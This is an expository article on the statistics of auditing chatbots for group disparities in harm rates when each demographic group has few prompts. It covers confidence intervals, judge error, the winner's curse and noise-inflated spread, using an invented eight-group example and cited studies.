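# Estimating differences in model behavior between groups when each group has few prompts

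## What is being estimated, and why few prompts are a problem

Evaluators audit a chatbot to find out whether it behaves worse towards some people than others. They give it prompts that describe people of different ages, sexes or religions, or that come from users with those attributes, and a judge (a person or another model) marks each output as harmful or not. The evaluators then compare the share of harmful outputs across groups. With thousands of prompts per group, this takes little more than counting. But some audits have only thirty prompts per group, and a group defined by a combination of attributes may have fewer than ten. A group that small can look far better or worse than the others by chance. Statisticians have met the same problem with hospitals, schools and small regions, and they have several ways of handling it, which sometimes give quite different answers.

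### Harm rates and disparities

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. A simulated user gives a name more common among men (Brian) or among women (Ashley) and asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates the answers for harmful differences in stereotyping between the names. The test has over 600 prompts.

A *group* is a set of prompts that share one or more demographic attributes of the person described or the person asking. Its *harm rate*, written $p$, is the probability that the judge marks the output as harmful or biased when the evaluator draws a prompt at random from the group's stated prompt population. A harm rate means little unless the prompt population is stated. OpenAI, for example, deliberately chose prompts an order of magnitude harder than ordinary traffic, then divided the score by ten to reach its headline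 figure of 0.0101.

Estimates also depend on the model used as a judge, and adding prompts will not resolve a disagreement between judges about what counts as harm. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models with two judge models. The judges gave stable measurements of needless refusals, but their verdicts on harmful answers varied substantially.

A *disparity* is the difference between a group's harm rate and a named reference rate, which may be another group's rate or the overall rate. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) write the usual definition of fairness as a small gap between each group's performance and performance on the whole dataset. The whole dataset includes the group, so a very large group's rate is almost necessarily close to the overall rate.

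Here is an invented audit of eight groups, with one output per prompt.

| Group | Harmful outputs / prompts | Raw mean | Standard error if the true rate were 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/200 | 10.0% | 2.2 points |
| B | 8/100 | 8.0% | 3.1 points |
| C | 9/60 | 15.0% | 4.0 points |
| D | 3/40 | 7.5% | 4.9 points |
| E | 5/25 | 20.0% | 6.1 points |
| F | 1/20 | 5.0% | 6.9 points |
| G | 3/10 | 30.0% | 9.7 points |
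| H | 0/10 | 0.0% | 9.7 points |
| Overall | 49/465 | 10.5% | 1.4 points |

The *raw mean*, or direct estimate, is the share of harmful outputs in a group's own sample. It estimates the group's harm rate. The *standard error* is how far the raw mean typically falls from that rate because of sampling alone.

### The standard error of a proportion

Score an output 1 if the judge marks it harmful and 0 if not. The average score is $p$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared score is also $p$, and the variance of a single score is therefore $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and taking the square root gives

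$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Evaluators do not know $p$, so they usually use the raw mean instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this version of the standard error for any benchmark with 0/1 scores, treating the questions as draws from a much larger unseen population. It is 2.1 percentage points for group A and 14.5 for group G.

For group H it comes to exactly zero, which is wrong because ten clean outputs do not prove that harm never happens. If H's true rate were 10.5%, all ten outputs would still be clean about a third of the time. The table avoids this problem by using the overall rate for every group.

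The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Rare harms are even harder to estimate, because the standard error can be as large as the rate itself. At a true rate of 1%, for example, a hundred prompts give a standard error of about one percentage point.

When two groups have independent samples, the estimated disparity between them is noisier than either group's estimated rate, because the variances of their raw means add. The 20-point gap between G and A has a standard error of 14.6 points. Nearly all of that error comes from G, so a million more prompts for A would only reduce it to 14.5.

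Real gaps can be much smaller than 20 points. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.20% of prompts attacking women and 0.04% of prompts attacking Muslims. For a gap of that size to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 3,700 independent prompts.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

The standard error describes scatter, and an estimate can also go wrong by aiming at the wrong place. *Bias* is the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

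$$MSE = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The raw mean is unbiased if the evaluator samples the group's prompts at random, so its mean squared error equals its variance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that direct estimates like this one are accurate for large groups and poor for small ones, because their variance typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the group.

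A biased estimate can have a smaller typical error than an unbiased one. Suppose the true harm rate in group G is 15%. With ten prompts, the raw mean is unbiased but has a mean squared error of $0.15 \times 0.85 / 10 = 0.0128$, which is a typical error of about 11 percentage points. An estimate that ignores G's data and is always 10.5% has a bias of 4.5 points and no variance, so its error is always 4.5 points.

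If group A, with its 200 prompts, had the same true rate, the raw mean would be more accurate than the lazy answer, typically missing by 2.5 points while the lazy answer would still miss by 4.5. Most of the dispute about small groups is over where between these two answers an estimate should fall, and whether smaller errors on average justify bias against a particular group.

### Four questions that may need different answers

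An evaluator with the table in hand might want to know any of these:

- What is group C's harm rate?
- How much higher is G's harm rate than A's?
- How much do the true rates differ across the eight groups? Their standard deviation is the *between-group spread*, written $\tau$ (tau).
- Which group fares worst?

One list of eight estimates can't give all four answers well. Shen and Louis (1998) explain in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* that no set of estimates can be best at once for the individual values, their histogram and their ranks. Their main example is the posterior mean, which averages over the values a group's rate might plausibly have, given its own data and a model of how groups vary. Posterior means minimise the expected squared error of the individual values, but they can represent the histogram or the ranks poorly.

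Compared with a histogram of the groups' true rates, a histogram of their raw means is too wide, because sampling error adds to any real differences. A histogram of their posterior means is too narrow, because each posterior mean is pulled toward the overall mean. The spread of the raw means therefore overestimates $\tau$, and the spread of the posterior means underestimates it.

Ranking groups raises a different problem. In the invented audit, the top and bottom groups, G and H, are the two with only ten prompts. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006), whose examples include health care providers, notes that ranking by raw estimates tends to push the units with the largest variances to the extremes, while ranking by test statistics tends to push the most precisely measured units there. It recommends choosing a ranking method to suit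 how the ranking will be used. Someone picking the worst tenth of units for inspection should penalise wrong classifications and need not care much about the order within the rest.

The harm rate of the worst group is another separate target, because the group with the highest raw mean ranks highest partly by chance. Statisticians call this kind of problem "prediction of ordered effects." *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) compares several predictors of the largest true effect.

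*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026), a paper on education trials that run at many sites, still scores estimates separately on the individual effects, their ranks and their distribution. In its simulations, how well an estimator performs depends on which of these the researcher wants to estimate.

### How combining attributes empties the cells

Groups quickly become small when evaluators look at combinations of attributes. Evaluators have good reason to do this, because a model may treat older Hispanic women badly without treating women, older people or Hispanic people badly on average.

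Herlihy and colleagues use an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Gender, age and ethnicity divide the patients into only 32 groups, so an even split would put about 156 in each. But eight groups have fewer than ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which hides any harm the system does to them.

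The problem gets much worse as attributes are added, because $k$ yes-or-no attributes define $2^k$ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a modest European list: three binary attributes, a three-valued gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Even without age, that makes $2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ groups. At a harm rate of 10%, a standard error of two percentage points requires 225 prompts per group, or 583,200 prompts for the whole audit.

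Chatbot audits already divide prompts into many groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks, or 528 combinations for each of its six models.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes, but still tested only pairs of attribute values, and only the 738 pairs with at least 50 personas. The largest of these pairs has more than twenty times as many personas as the smallest. The study measured what models attribute to people, such as anxiety or depression, rather than harm, but the shortage of data is the same. Its main sample was too sparse to detect an interaction between caste and class that appeared in 12 of 13 open models when the study changed the identities within otherwise fixed personas.

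### Ten outputs from one prompt are not ten prompts

Patients are scarce, but a chatbot will answer as often as anyone likes. Why not just run it more?

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, show what an evaluator can produce cheaply. They crossed 30 career-advice prompts with eight identities, which gave every group the same 30 requests and each model 240 inputs. The groups are perfectly balanced. Each one still covers only 30 situations, and if the outcome were a harm with a true rate of 10%, each group's raw mean would have a standard error of 5.5 points. (They studied tone and refusals, and took one answer per input.)

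Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces the standard error by less than the formula gives when $n$ counts outputs. Suppose the evaluator samples ten outputs for each of group G's ten prompts and finds that 30 of the 100 are harmful. Putting $n = 100$ into the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points. But if three of the prompts produce harmful outputs every time and the other seven never do, the extra ninety outputs add no information about G, and the standard error is still 14.5 points.

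In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that prompt $i$ yields a harmful output. With $n$ prompts and $K$ outputs for each, the variance of the group's estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

The left-hand term inside the brackets comes from which prompts the evaluator drew, so it does not depend on $K$. Miller gives an example in which the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Drawing two outputs per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, drawing four cuts it by half, and no number of outputs can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten prompts with ten outputs each then have an *effective sample size* of 25, meaning they are as precise as 25 independent prompts with one output each. More outputs per prompt could not raise this above 30.

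*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 200 prompts with eight responses each, and averages within each prompt before averaging across the 200. Computing the standard error from those 200 prompt averages avoids the false precision that comes from treating the 1,600 responses as independent.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, does not solve the problem. In Miller's evenly spread case, a temperature of zero turns every $p_i$ into 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within prompts but triples the variance between prompts, and resampling can no longer reduce the total variance.

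Generating several outputs per prompt can sometimes help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found that the noise from generating answers usually exceeded the noise from drawing questions, so averaging several answers per question made the comparison considerably more precise. However, comparing models question by question removes much of the variation between questions, and that variation remains when estimating a harm rate for a single group.

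Repeating the same prompts is enough in one case, when the evaluator is interested only in those prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different error bars. A harm rate describes the wider population, so new prompts improve the estimate more than new answers to old prompts do. When no more new prompts are available, the evaluator has to decide how to use the few there are.

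Five views compete on that decision:

- Report each group's raw mean with an interval wide enough to show how little the data settle.
- Use empirical Bayes, which pulls noisy rates towards a common value by an amount estimated from the groups' own data.
- Fit a multilevel model, a regression that shares information between groups with attributes in common and can also account for differences between prompts.
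- Test every group for a disparity and control how many false alarms the whole set of tests produces.
- Weight each prompt by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that the estimate reflects the intended mix of prompts and not the mix in the sample.

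## Reporting each group's own rate with an interval

The simplest of the five approaches reports each group's raw mean with an interval around it. Each group's result depends only on its own data, so G's rate stays at 30% if the evaluator adds a ninth group or corrects a judging mistake in group A. If a model treats one small group badly, good results in other groups can't dilute the evidence. Anyone can recompute the rate from two counts or apply another method to the same counts.

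The raw mean is also unbiased, which helps when results from many studies are averaged. If twenty laboratories each test group G with ten fresh prompts, their raw means will vary widely, but the average of those means will probably be close to G's true harm rate. If each laboratory instead moved its estimate halfway towards the overall rate, the average would be about halfway between G's true rate and the overall rate, however many laboratories took part.

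The price is a wide interval for every small group. The interval also has to be accurate, and the one in most textbooks isn't.

### Why the textbook interval fails

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share that really do contain it is the procedure's *coverage*. The textbook procedure takes the raw mean $\hat p$ and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

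$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, but ten scores of 0 or 1 are too few for this to hold reliably. For group F, with one harmful output in 20, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a harm rate can't be negative. For group H, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

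The interval's coverage is also bad. At a true rate of 10.5%, about a third of ten-prompt samples contain no harmful output, and they all give this zero-width interval, which misses the true rate. Across all possible samples, the "95%" interval contains the true rate 67% of the time. More prompts don't help much if the harm is rare. At a true rate of 1%, coverage is 63% even with a hundred prompts.

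Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulation to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the results, also fell short. For example, resampling ten clean outputs always gives ten clean outputs. The 92.5% figure is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, and the textbook interval performs worst near zero, where harm rates tend to be.

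### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, changes one thing. The textbook formula computes the standard error at the raw mean, so a sample that happens to come out low also looks more precise than it is. Wilson computes it at each candidate rate $p$ instead, and keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the raw mean:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

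Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval for group G runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. To check the lower end, suppose the true rate were 10.8%. The standard error for a sample of ten prompts would then be 9.8 points, and G's observed rate of 30% is 1.96 standard errors above 10.8%.

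| Group | Harmful outputs / prompts | Raw mean | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/200 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| B | 8/100 | 8.0% | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| C | 9/60 | 15.0% | 6.0% to 24.0% | 8.1% to 26.1% |
| D | 3/40 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| E | 5/25 | 20.0% | 4.3% to 35.7% | 8.9% to 39.1% |
| F | 1/20 | 5.0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
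| G | 3/10 | 30.0% | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| H | 0/10 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 27.8% |

The *exact binomial interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, avoids the normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. For G the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.3%. For H the upper end solves $(1-p)^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 30.8%. An evaluator who only wants to know how high H's rate might be can put the whole 5% on one side and solve $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$, which gives 25.9%. Ten clean outputs are therefore compatible with a model that does harm one time in four.

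The *Beta-posterior interval* is a Bayesian interval that initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $x$ harmful outputs in $n$ prompts, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+x$ and $1+n-x$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. It runs from 10.9% to 61.0% for G and from 0.2% to 28.5% for H. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

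None of the three intervals has exactly 95% coverage in every case. With ten prompts and a true rate of 10.5%, the exact interval contains the true rate 98.5% of the time, and the other two about 92%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are wider. Averaged over many true rates, the Wilson and Beta intervals have close to 95% coverage, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. But the Beta interval depends on its starting assumption, and it was too wide in small samples when they drew the true rates from a narrow range around 17%.

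The choice of formula can matter. G's Wilson interval starts a quarter of a percentage point above the overall rate of 10.5%, but its exact interval starts well below that rate. The Wilson interval is therefore weak evidence that G is worse than average, especially since G has the highest raw mean of the eight groups and the highest raw mean tends to be an overestimate.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. The simulations used artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. In nearly all of them, bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them below 100 items. His free software package, evalstats, chooses the interval method automatically.

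### An interval for the gap between two groups

A disparity between groups needs its own interval. The textbook method adds the variances of the two groups' estimated rates, which gives an interval of −8.7 to 48.7 points for G minus A. This method has the same faults as the single-group one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its coverage was far below target in small samples.

Newcombe's hybrid score interval, from 1998, builds the interval for the gap out of the two groups' Wilson limits. Writing $l$ and $u$ for the lower and upper limits, and $d = \hat p_1 - \hat p_2$ for the observed gap, it runs

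$$\text{from } d - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \ \text{ to } \ d + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

For G minus A, that interval is 0.2 to 50.5 points. The Bayesian alternative, which takes a few lines of code, is to draw thousands of plausible rates for G and for A from their Beta distributions, subtract them pair by pair, and keep the middle 95% of the differences. This gives an interval of roughly 0 to 51 points, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the method's coverage was excellent at every sample size they tried. Under either method, the data are compatible with anything from almost no gap to one of about 50 points.

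Readers often skip this step and check whether two groups' separate intervals overlap. Suppose a ninth group had 36 harmful outputs in 200 prompts. Its Wilson interval would run from 13.3% to 23.9%, which overlaps A's, but the interval for the gap between them would run from 1.2 to 14.8 points, which excludes zero. The checks disagree because separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, $h_1 + h_2$, while the gap's interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds about $\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$. With equal half-widths, the overlap check requires a gap 41% larger.

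Many charts use bars of one standard error, which mislead in the opposite direction. If two groups of equal size have the same true rate, these bars fail to overlap about 16% of the time.

Arawjo shows that comparing results by eye is unreliable with small samples. He ran eight versions of an instruction on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a developer choosing a version from those alone. Picking the tallest bar on a chart of the results led to a suboptimal version in 43% of draws. Adding standard-error bars didn't help, because they separated the versions in only 0.1% of draws. Bootstrap intervals for the difference between two versions contained the true difference at most 88% of the time. The intervals that evalstats uses were wide enough to be reliable, but because of that width they ruled out the worst version in only 3% of draws, compared with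 97% when each draw had 80 tickets.

In that example, every version received the same tickets. An audit is similar when its prompts are identical except for the group they name, and the interval should then be calculated from the differences within each prompt. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for this case. Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

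### Metrics that small samples distort

Raw harm rates are at least unbiased at any sample size, but many other metrics are not. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues analysed fifteen metrics computed from counts of correct and incorrect classifications, including accuracy, precision and recall. They found that sample size alone can shift such metrics or make them jump erratically when a single observation changes, so two groups of unequal size may appear to differ even when the classifier treats them alike.

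For example, suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a safety filter's recall in each group, meaning the share of harmful outputs the filter catches. The denominator is the number of harmful outputs, which is random. When a small sample contains none, recall is zero divided by zero. However the evaluator handles those cases (dropping them or recording 0% or 100%), the choice affects small groups far more than large ones.

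Briscoe and colleagues propose two remedies. The first tests whether a gap between two groups is likely if their underlying performance is the same. The second, cross-prior smoothing, mixes a small group's counts with scaled-down counts from a larger reference group, which should have at least 100 samples. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, and the income data in Folktables, which come from US census surveys, smoothing reduced the error of all fifteen metrics and left fewer of them undefined. However, it loses the main advantage of reporting each group separately, because a group's figure now depends on which reference group the evaluator picks.

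### Minimum group sizes

Some evaluators avoid very wide intervals by not reporting small groups. evalstats gives no statistics below 15 items, and the study of Indian personas described earlier tested only pairs of attributes with at least 50 personas. These limits are partly conventions. Arawjo says that his simulations only loosely informed the figure of 15, which is about where it is hardest for a test to limit false alarms and still detect real differences. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, the Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to its target even with three items.

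A minimum of 15 prompts per group would remove G and H from the invented audit, the groups with the highest and lowest raw means. A minimum of 50 would remove five of the eight groups. Merging those five into "other" gives 12 harmful outputs in 105 prompts, or 11.4%, with a Wilson interval of 6.7% to 18.9%. This is close to the overall rate, but it combines groups whose raw means run from 0% to 30%. If the model's true rate of harmful outputs for G is 30%, the table won't show it.

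Readers can at least see from an interval of 11% to 60% that the evaluator doesn't know the group's rate precisely, but they can easily mistake a missing row for a clean result. Printing the counts and the interval for every group takes little effort, and later auditors can add to the counts.

### How recent audits report small groups

Even a group with ten thousand prompts can be a small sample if the harm is rare enough. Al Hasan and Biswas used between 15,499 and 20,945 prompts for each group from ToxiGen, a benchmark of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and printed the groups' rates of harmful answers without intervals. Only the toxic prompts, about half of the benchmark, count towards these rates, so a rate of 0.01% corresponds to roughly one harmful answer. For the safest models, many of the differences between groups are between one harmful answer and two or three.

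The study does report 95% intervals for whole benchmarks, but they fail in well-known ways. Several models score 0.00 ± 0.00 on XSTest, which has 200 toxic prompts. With no harmful answers in 200, the exact one-sided upper bound is 1.5%. Others score 0.44 ± 0.92, an interval that extends below zero. Every model also scores 0.00 ± 0.00 on BOLD, a set of prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The study counts no toxic prompts in BOLD, so the rate, as the study defines it, is zero divided by zero.

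For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with people who have disabilities to draw up twelve categories of harm and write 175 prompts, at least ten for each category. Three models answered every prompt. The share of harmful answers was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The paper gives no intervals for these rates, though it notes that several findings rest on small cells and are only "directional." One such finding is that half of the answers to harmless-looking prompts about mental health reinforced harmful patterns. The whole mental health category has twelve prompts. Six harmful outputs from twelve prompts would have a Wilson interval of 25% to 75%, and three models' answers to the same twelve prompts aren't equivalent to answers to thirty-six different prompts.

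In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used statistical tests instead of a minimum group size. They asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and they checked which other attributes the model filled in. They combined each of 79 attribute values with 36 scenarios, so each value has 36 stories per model and language. They kept an association if it passed exact tests, corrected for the number of tests, and if the filled-in trait appeared at least twice as often with the fixed value as it did overall.

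This filter protects against reporting flukes, but it can miss many associations when a group has only 36 stories. If a trait appears in 10% of stories overall and in 8 of the 36 about one group, the group's rate is 22%, more than double the overall rate, but the Wilson interval runs from 12% to 38%. An association missing from the published list may be absent from the model's stories, or the sample may have been too small to detect it.

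The study also uses some very broad values. Disability, for example, is either "no disability" or "some disability." This helps avoid empty cells, but it treats blind people and people with dyslexia as one group. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this could hide differences between such groups. An even mix of their vision prompts and their neurodiversity prompts would have a harm rate of about 27%, ten points away from the rate for either set alone.

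### Intervals leave out judging error

Every interval so far treats the judge's verdicts as correct. If the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate settles not at $p$ but at

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

More prompts only narrow the interval around this wrong number. The judge's errors can also create a false disparity. Suppose the true harm rate is 20% for both groups. The judge never flags a harmless output, but it catches 90% of the harm to one group and 50% of the harm to the other. The measured rates will be 18% and 10%, and with enough prompts the eight-point gap will look certain.

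Kim and colleagues found much worse misses than that when they ran OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech classifier on responses their annotators had labelled harmful. The tools flagged 1% and 2% of the responses, and neither caught anything outside the stereotyping category. This is unsurprising, because the tools are meant to detect overt abuse, not pity or dangerous cooking advice for a blind person. A capable language model with a good rubric should do better, but an audit that relied on these tools would have reported almost no harm, with a narrow interval.

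The rates from Al Hasan and Biswas's two judge models also differed by far more than the reported margins of error. With a Llama model as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts, plus or minus 0.02 points. With a Qwen model as the judge, the rate was 1.12%, which is about ten times as high. The difference is about fifty times the margin of error.

Human labels are also imperfect. In a study by Kim and colleagues, two people labelled each response, and they disagreed on 27% of the responses. Among those they agreed on, 17.5% were labelled harmful. After a fifth annotator settled the disagreements, the rate for all responses was 23.6%. That six-point difference is larger than the textbook margin of error for 525 independent responses, which is 3.6 points.

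Checking that a judge mostly agrees with people isn't enough. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against human labels (1 is perfect agreement) produced false alarms in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. The check may also be too small to estimate the judge's error rate precisely. Le Jeune and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones on 30 stories and found four contradictions about the character's profession, which gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 30% for that error rate.

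Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random subset of the outputs, the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from theirs on that subset, and then corrects the judge's average on the full set by that amount. The corrected interval includes the uncertainty about the judge, so it is wider. If people label $m$ of a group's $n$ outputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's, the effective sample size is

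$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)}$$

Group C has 60 prompts. If people label 15 of its outputs and $\rho^2$ is 0.4, Arawjo's minimum for a useful judge, the estimate for C is as precise as one from about 21 human-labelled outputs. For G and H the calculation isn't worth doing, because a person can read all ten outputs.

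## How noise exaggerates the gaps between groups

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups with 20 prompts each, and the model's true harm rate is 10% for every group. Each group's raw mean is unbiased, but the results will almost certainly seem to show large disparities. For any one group, the model has a 13.3% chance of producing at least four harmful outputs, a raw mean of 20% or more. The chance that this happens for none of the 20 groups is $(1-0.133)^{20}$, or about 6%. So in about 94% of such audits, at least one group will appear to have at least twice the true harm rate. In about 59%, at least one group will have a raw mean of 25% or more.

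The highest of the 20 raw means is 24% on average, and the lowest is zero in more than nine out of ten audits. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is therefore typically about 24 points, even though the model treats every group alike. With 200 prompts per group, the gap would still be about 8 points.

### The winner's curse

If the evaluator retests the worst-looking group with fresh prompts, its new rate will be 10% on average. The first rate was too high because the evaluator picked the group for having a high rate, not because anyone miscalculated it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, although in a harm audit the "winner" is the group that seems to fare worst. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is especially large when many candidates are close to first place, as they are when all the true rates are equal.

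Correcting for this exaggeration could mean several things. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after randomised experiments, separates three quantities. Suppose an evaluator selects the group that looks worst, which has a raw mean of 30% and a true rate of 12%, while the group that actually fares worst has a true rate of 18%. The raw mean overstates the selected group's true rate by 18 points and the highest true rate by 12 points. The remaining 6 points, called regret, are the difference between the two true rates, which results from picking the wrong group. Someone deciding whether to fix the model's behaviour towards the selected group needs the first figure, while someone who wants to know how badly the model treats the worst-treated group needs the second.

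Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for how the evaluator picked the group. One remedy is to widen every group's interval until there is a 95% chance that they all contain their groups' true rates, so that it doesn't matter which group the evaluator picks. With eight groups, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.4%. For group G in the invented audit, which had 3 harmful outputs in 10 prompts, this widens the Wilson interval from 11–60% to about 7–70%, which includes the overall rate of 10.5%.

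This interval is often wider than necessary, since groups far behind the leader had little chance of being selected. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" makes a smaller adjustment when fewer groups are close to the leader, and almost none when one group is clearly ahead. It also extends the interval further below the winner's observed value than above it. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals than earlier methods by adding some randomness to the selection, and report that the selected groups are nearly as good as the actual top few.

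### Why the smallest groups fill both ends of a ranking

The raw means of small groups vary more, so they're more likely to land far from the average in either direction. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, give a formula for how much more likely. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and single measurements within a group have standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the mean of $n$ measurements exceeds a cut-off $c$ is

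$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For any cut-off above the average, this chance rises as $n$ falls. The same is true, in reverse, for a cut-off below the average.

Their example is radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,677 homes across 274 counties in the eastern United States. Some counties had only one measured home and one had 261. They set a cut-off that would catch a tenth of counties on average, in a model where a county's true radon level has nothing to do with how many homes were measured. By the formula, a county with one measurement passes the cut-off 20% of the time, and a county with a hundred passes it 7% of the time. (Shrinking the estimates creates the opposite problem, with well-sampled counties taking too many of the top places.)

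*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes how American foundations spent heavily on splitting up large schools, partly because rankings like this showed small schools overrepresented among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. If size made no difference, one or two of the 50 smallest schools should have been in the top 50. Six were, but nine were in the bottom 50, and a chart of fifth-grade maths scores showed almost no overall relation to school size. Kidney cancer rates in US counties show the same pattern, with both the lowest and the highest in thinly populated rural counties.

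If all eight groups in the invented audit had a true rate of 10.5%, at least one of the two ten-prompt groups, G and H, would still have an observed rate of at least 30% about 15% of the time. Group A, with 200 prompts, would practically never have an observed rate that high.

### What noise adds to the variance

A single number for the spread of all the groups may seem safer than a ranking, but noise inflates that too. The cleanest proof is for the variance, and comes from Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Let $p_k$ be the true rate of group $k$ out of $K$ groups, $\hat p_k$ its raw mean and $s_k$ its standard error. The variance of the raw means is

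$$V = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\sum_k \hat p_k^2 - K\,\bar{\hat p}^{\,2}\right)$$

where the bar marks the average across groups. The expected square of any estimate equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, so $\text{E}[\hat p_k^2] = p_k^2 + s_k^2$. The average of the raw means also has some sampling variance. If the groups' samples are independent, that variance is $\sum_k s_k^2/K^2$. Putting both into the formula gives

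$$\text{E}[V] = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - K\bar p^2\right) + \frac{1}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sum_k s_k^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k^2$$

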